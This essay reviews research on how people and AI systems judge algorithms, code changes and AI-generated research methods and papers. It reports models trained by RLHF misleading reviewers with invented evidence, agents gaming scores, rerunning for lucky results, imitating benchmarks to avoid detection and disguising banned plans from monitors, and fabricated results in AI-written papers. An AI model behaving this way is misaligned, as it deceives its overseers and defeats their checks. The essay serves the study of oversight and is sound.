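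Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two algorithms, each of which supplied the recommendations for half of the decisions. The simple one took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. If a store had sold 10, 20 and 30 bags, and the weights were 20%, 30% and 50%, the algorithm would recommend 23. The other used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of sales, along with information about promotions and holidays.

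The employees accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't understand. In 31 interviews with 14 people at the company, the researchers found a likely reason, which they call overconfident troubleshooting. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, employees could see where the number came from and think of a story about why it was wrong. For example, they might decide that 23 bags was too many because the previous week's sales had been unusually good. They couldn't second-guess the machine-learning algorithm this way because they couldn't see how it arrived at its numbers.

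Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales. On average, these overrides were probably false rejections, although some may have been right.

The algorithms also differed in ways other than readability. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning algorithm, and the researchers think this made employees more willing to rely on something they couldn't examine. The experiment can't show how much difference readability alone would make. A company could get some of the same benefit for a readable design by having the people who must approve it help test it.

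The result complicates the case for readable designs, such as Google's scheduling rule for its data centres. A reviewer who can read a rule may find a real fault in it, but may also find a convincing reason to reject a rule that works. When tests are easy to run, the reviewer can check. For example, an engineer who thinks a scheduling rule mishandles large jobs can run the original and an altered version on past workloads before overruling it. Tapestry's staff could similarly have recorded how their changes turned out.

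### Answers trained to win approval

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an algorithm is trained to win its reviewers' approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. In machine search terms, human approval is the evaluator.

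The researchers compared models before and after this training on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

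The trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests the reviewers thought of. The researchers had not asked for this behaviour. Reviewers reject a program that fails an obvious test but approve one that fails only in an unusual case, so the training favoured errors that people were unlikely to notice.

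These were small models by current standards, and the reviewers had little time. A specialist who spends weeks on one discovered design has a much better chance of finding a subtle error. Newer results don't show whether the effect has grown or shrunk. METR's maintainers rejected many changes by later models, so passing tests and looking plausible often did not convince them. But unlike Wen's team, METR did not compare models before and after training on human approval.

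Machine searches should leave reviewers' impressions out of the score where possible. If a search uses those impressions to choose between candidates, the reviewers' approval of the winner is weaker evidence that it works. The same is true of any other score used in a search.

### What AI reviewers miss

Good advice from an AI model doesn't always improve a human reviewer's decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with professional radiologists. Giving them an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them more information about the context of a case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which counts the same evidence twice when a radiologist and the AI system both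 react to the same shadow on a scan.

Two studies from November 2026 tested AI reviewers working alone. They show how reliable an AI reviewer's advice might be, but not how people would use it.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to a stronger set of tests or a comparison with the official fix. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

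| AI reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

Opus caught more errors at higher effort, but even at the best setting it approved 45% of the wrong changes. At low effort, it sometimes approved a change without any recorded reasoning.

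Such a reviewer is still useful as a filter. Shen and colleagues counted about one in six of the Django changes that pass the benchmark as wrong. Out of 1,000 such changes, Opus at medium effort would approve about 785 of the 833 correct ones and 79 of the 167 wrong ones. Wrong changes would make up 9% of those approved, down from 17% of the original set, but Opus would also reject about 48 correct ones.

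Across all the benchmark's projects, about 19% of the changes that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. METR's maintainers rejected a much larger share. The two figures cover different projects and models, but the comparison suggests that many of the maintainers' objections concerned style, or faults that the stronger tests would also miss.

Some of the labels in the table are questionable. An AI model that checked them judged that, for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the original problem report may not require what the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepted one of these changes might have been right. Without them, only 23 wrong changes remain, too few to show clearly that more effort helps. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers, but they registered their plan for the Opus tests in advance and published results that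 are not very favorable to such reviewers.

Familiarity with the official fix didn't seem to help either. Given only the problem report, Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes that weren't already in the report, presumably because it had seen the fixes in training. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where it appeared to rely on this memory, compared with 46% in its other reviews. The changes in the first group may have been harder to judge, but a reviewer who remembers a correct solution could also overlook a small difference from it. People who know a standard design well may make the same mistake.

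Asking the AI reviewer to explain itself has drawbacks as well as benefits. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge short Python and Java programs. In one version the models gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain any fault and propose a fix. Requiring explanations and fixes raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%, while false acceptances stayed at about 1%.

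The explanations were usually helpful. When the reviewing models correctly rejected a faulty program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time, and other AI models judged that nearly all the explanations identified the real fault. When the reviewing models rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run, so applying one without testing it could have broken working code.

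The two studies found very different rates of false acceptance, mainly, it seems, because their faulty programs were so different. Most of Farrag's were short functions that contained a planted error and failed the available tests. Shen and colleagues chose changes that had already passed one set of tests, which removed the obvious failures. A search filters designs in a similar way, by discarding any candidate that its evaluator identifies as bad. Shen and colleagues' rates are therefore probably the better guide to how an AI reviewer would do on discovered designs, even though Django fixes are much less strange than those designs.

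Farrag also showed the models the results of running each program on the examples in its instructions. This reduced false rejections by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5. Errors in the programs' labels were a bigger problem than the reviewers' errors. Further checks found faults in 79 programs labelled correct, including some that failed only with very large numbers or unusual text. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

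In one round of these checks, Farrag examined every program labeled correct that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation, and confirmed 39 new faults. In 29 of those cases, the explanation from a model that rejected the program had already identified the fault. A person who trusted the label over the explanation in those cases would have approved a faulty program despite having a correct description of the fault.

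## Reviewing research methods invented by AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also search for new research methods. A reviewer must then judge both the idea and the experiments that support it, and often the same agents produced both. In April 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of such a review. Its agents had looked for better ways to train a strong AI model with help from a weak one.

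### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Language models learn partly from examples labelled by people, for instance by marking the better of two replies to a message. If models become more capable than their labellers, some labels will be wrong in ways the labellers can't see. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a weak model label training data for a stronger one and trying to make the stronger model outperform the weak one.

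The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the strong model would do so 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels, a gap of 20 points. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after training with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points and scores 0.23. It would score 0.97 if it reached 79.4%, and 0 if it only matched its teacher.

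In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only scores.

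In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human researchers'.

The researchers had tuned only published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also request unlimited scores on the same test data, so luck probably inflated the winning score, as it does in any long search.

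### An intuitive method and an alien one

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' methods as intuitive and simple. One of the simpler ones, MDL Curriculum, scored 0.68. It first trains the strong model for two passes on the half of the examples on which the weak teacher is most confident, since those labels are more likely to be right. It then trains the model for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate, so that the doubtful labels change it only gradually.

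Overlap Density, which the researchers call alien, scored 0.75. It trains on only half of the examples and chooses them mainly by how the strong model represents them. Before training on the task, the strong model turns each example into a long list of numbers, and similar examples get similar lists. Overlap Density favours an example if:

- a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict the teacher's label from the list
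- the examples with the most similar lists have the same label
- many other examples have similar lists
- the teacher is about 89% confident in the label, rather than much more or much less confident

Suppose the teacher labels the first reply as better in one example, and nine of the ten most similar examples have the same label. The label fits how the strong model represents the data, so Overlap Density will probably keep the example. If only two of the ten have that label, the teacher may well have mislabeled the example.

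The last rule is surprising because MDL Curriculum starts with the labels that the teacher is most confident about. According to a comment in the published pseudocode, a very confident teacher may be relying on a shortcut, and a very uncertain one adds noise. A reviewer could test this by ablating each rule.

Overlap Density is therefore alien only in that people would probably not have thought of it. They can follow it once they see it. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have. This is an impression from specialists in the problem, not a timed comparison. They had also expected many of the successful directions to fail, so if they had screened the ideas before anyone ran an experiment, they would probably have rejected some that worked.

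### Other datasets and a production model

The researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and code, where the strong model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice that of the methods people had tuned. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate on code.

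A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its own models, showed no clear gain. The score on new test data rose by 0.5 points, which is within normal variation. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 in the original search.

EM Posterior estimates the probability that each of the teacher's labels is wrong, then corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences. On Anthropic's data, these preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, by making the model choose between two replies without reasoning first. The trial covered only one method, so it provides little evidence about the others.

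Both disappointing results have a similar cause, and someone who understood the methods could have checked for it in advance. Measuring how good the strong model's untrained guesses are on a new task takes much less compute than training the model.

### Exploits that the researchers had not predicted

Some agents raised their scores without learning anything from the weak teacher. They exploited patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem usually being right, or used the unlimited scoring to keep lucky results. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game, but none had predicted these exploits. When the researchers blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

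Testing on ordinary held-out data did not expose all of the exploits. Methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on the different or harder problems the researchers had held out, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. For example, a method that relies on finding the most common answer to a mathematics problem would not work on a dataset where the task is to choose between two chat replies, because there would be no common answer to find.

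### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

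Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The evaluator combined these scores using their geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed while neglecting one benchmark.

The study also built some review into the search. Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. One AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts. Another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work. The agent could not edit the paper after seeing the results, so it could not make up a justification to fit them.

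For all ten failures, the agents found methods that also helped on a benchmark they had never seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

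In Anthropic's summary of the study, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

The test for damage to general abilities was fairly weak. It rejected a method only if a score fell by more than normal variation could explain, which usually meant a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Someone deciding whether to use one of these methods would need a larger test.

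The methods were mostly familiar. For sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique. When the researchers made some agents propose more novel methods, the result in a simulated safety audit was much better for one failure and worse for another.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The search used the audit as its evaluator, so the 65% does not come from an independent test.

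A monitor also read the full record of every attempt in the main study, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same training, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark while trying to avoid detection, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported method.

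The true rate could be higher, because the monitor could count only the cheating it detected. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The disguised plans are also a reason to check an agent's written explanation against its code.

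### Alien science

In the April study, the researchers could still follow everything they reviewed. Anthropic uses the term "alien science" for a possible future in which agents' ideas are too hard for people to verify or contain errors that people can't catch. Wen and colleagues expect such ideas to appear eventually if searches reward only good scores.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors could become harder to find even if no agent means to deceive anyone. One reason is that training on human approval favours errors that people miss, as it did in the 2024 experiment with time-limited reviewers. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing a model for hidden scheming might use a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

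Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results from similar agents. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 10% if the same blind spot causes every error. A reviewer could check each study carefully and still be far too confident in a conclusion drawn from all three.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic about experimental work than conceptual work, because experimental work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. People can check conceptual work only by thinking about it. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decided whether a method worked in their study.

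Someone still has to judge whether a good benchmark score means that a model will behave well in use. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the hardest judgments to supervise. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose a wrong answer, but if a company mistakenly concludes that a powerful model is safe, the first failure could be a catastrophe.

### Training agents to be checkable

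Wen and colleagues suggest legibility training, which rewards a model for producing work that others can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes one approach, a game between two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover must sometimes argue for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. The verifier trains on problems with known answers and learns which arguments to trust. The two models take turns training, and eventually honest solutions should contain what the verifier needs to tell them from dishonest ones.

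This is more promising than training for approval alone, because the verifier keeps meeting convincing wrong answers and learning to reject them.

Training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained with a prover-verifier game, which rewards solutions that are easy to check, solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. They called the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoided it by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The original solutions were right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9%. A model trained with the original game scored 22.3% on the same test.

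This might not make alien science safe to use. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their verifier was a small language model, and a person may need a different kind of argument. Training also required problems with known answers, which are scarce in new research.

In addition, the rewriting model only had to preserve the final answer. Any valid argument for the answer will do for a school mathematics problem, but a clear explanation of a new training method could mislead reviewers about where the method will work if it differs from the real mechanism. In the August study, a monitor reduced this risk by comparing each short paper with the code, but that only checks what the method does, not why it works.

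### Human reviews of AI-written papers

Experts have also reviewed complete research papers by AI systems, and so far they have mostly found ordinary weaknesses. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Analemma that wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, using a scale from 0 to 10 on which 6 means good enough for a leading conference.

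The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, only two averaged 6. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of the reviews, most often because the system had tested an idea on too few datasets or in too few settings. Reviewers rated the presentation higher than the contribution.

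The reviewers also carried out an integrity audit, comparing each paper with its code, logs and raw results. They formally flagged 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Invented methods or baselines were mentioned in 22 reviews, fabricated or unverifiable results in 21 and made-up references in 16. Someone who read only the paper could easily have missed a method that didn't match the code. Even with the code, reviewers did not always notice the same things. One paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one reviewer raised concerns about integrity.

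Two of the named reviewers also helped develop FARS, so the reviewers were not entirely independent. An AI reviewer gave the papers a higher average score than people did (5.00 compared with 3.23, counting each paper equally), but it rated fewer of them 6 or above (1.8% compared with 11.4%).

Someone who has spent months on the same question can review an answer in more depth. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

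The agents did nearly all of the engineering. They began with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data and concluded that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other reviewer, David Africa, found the writing so dense that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done. The ideas were well within the reviewers' understanding, but the agents' writing made the papers hard to follow.

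The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are a very small sample, although a run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions failed in similar ways. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections, but the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewers found some minor results interesting, including that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

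### How often experts agree

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) search for "alien" ideas, which make sense but which no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas. One model estimated whether a given set of three ideas would fit together in a paper, and another estimated whether any group of authors had the background to combine them. The search picked sets that fitted together but that no group seemed likely to try.

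Ten paid experts then rated 40 of the resulting proposals without knowing where they came from. The alien ideas and Claude's choices both averaged 4.03 for overall quality, random combinations averaged 3.75, and Gemini's choices averaged 3.68. With ten ideas from each source, differences this small may be due to chance. Claude also wrote up every proposal, including the random ones, which may have made poor combinations sound sensible.

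The researchers also turned the 40 ideas into short experimental reports and had 50 experts compare one pair each, with five experts judging each of ten pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but the uncertainty range is 54 to 80%, so it's unclear whether the AI judge agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other.

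Two experts who agree on 58% of pairs could each be right 70% of the time, assuming that one report in each pair is really better and that they judge independently. Both would be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time. Real experts may do worse, because they can share a mistaken preference, and nobody knows which of these reports was actually better.

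Reviewers also often disagree about research by people. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better about 61% of the time.

Bao and colleagues also asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from questions in the scientists' own recent papers, and 5,259 scientists gave usable answers. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. A hypothesis's chance of being true affected their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. Giving more weight to the chance of being true is often sensible, since a failed experiment can be expensive.

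More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or likely to be true. They may have had less time or better ideas of their own. Everyone in the survey knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the study can't show whether these scientists would have been more interested in the same ideas from a colleague.
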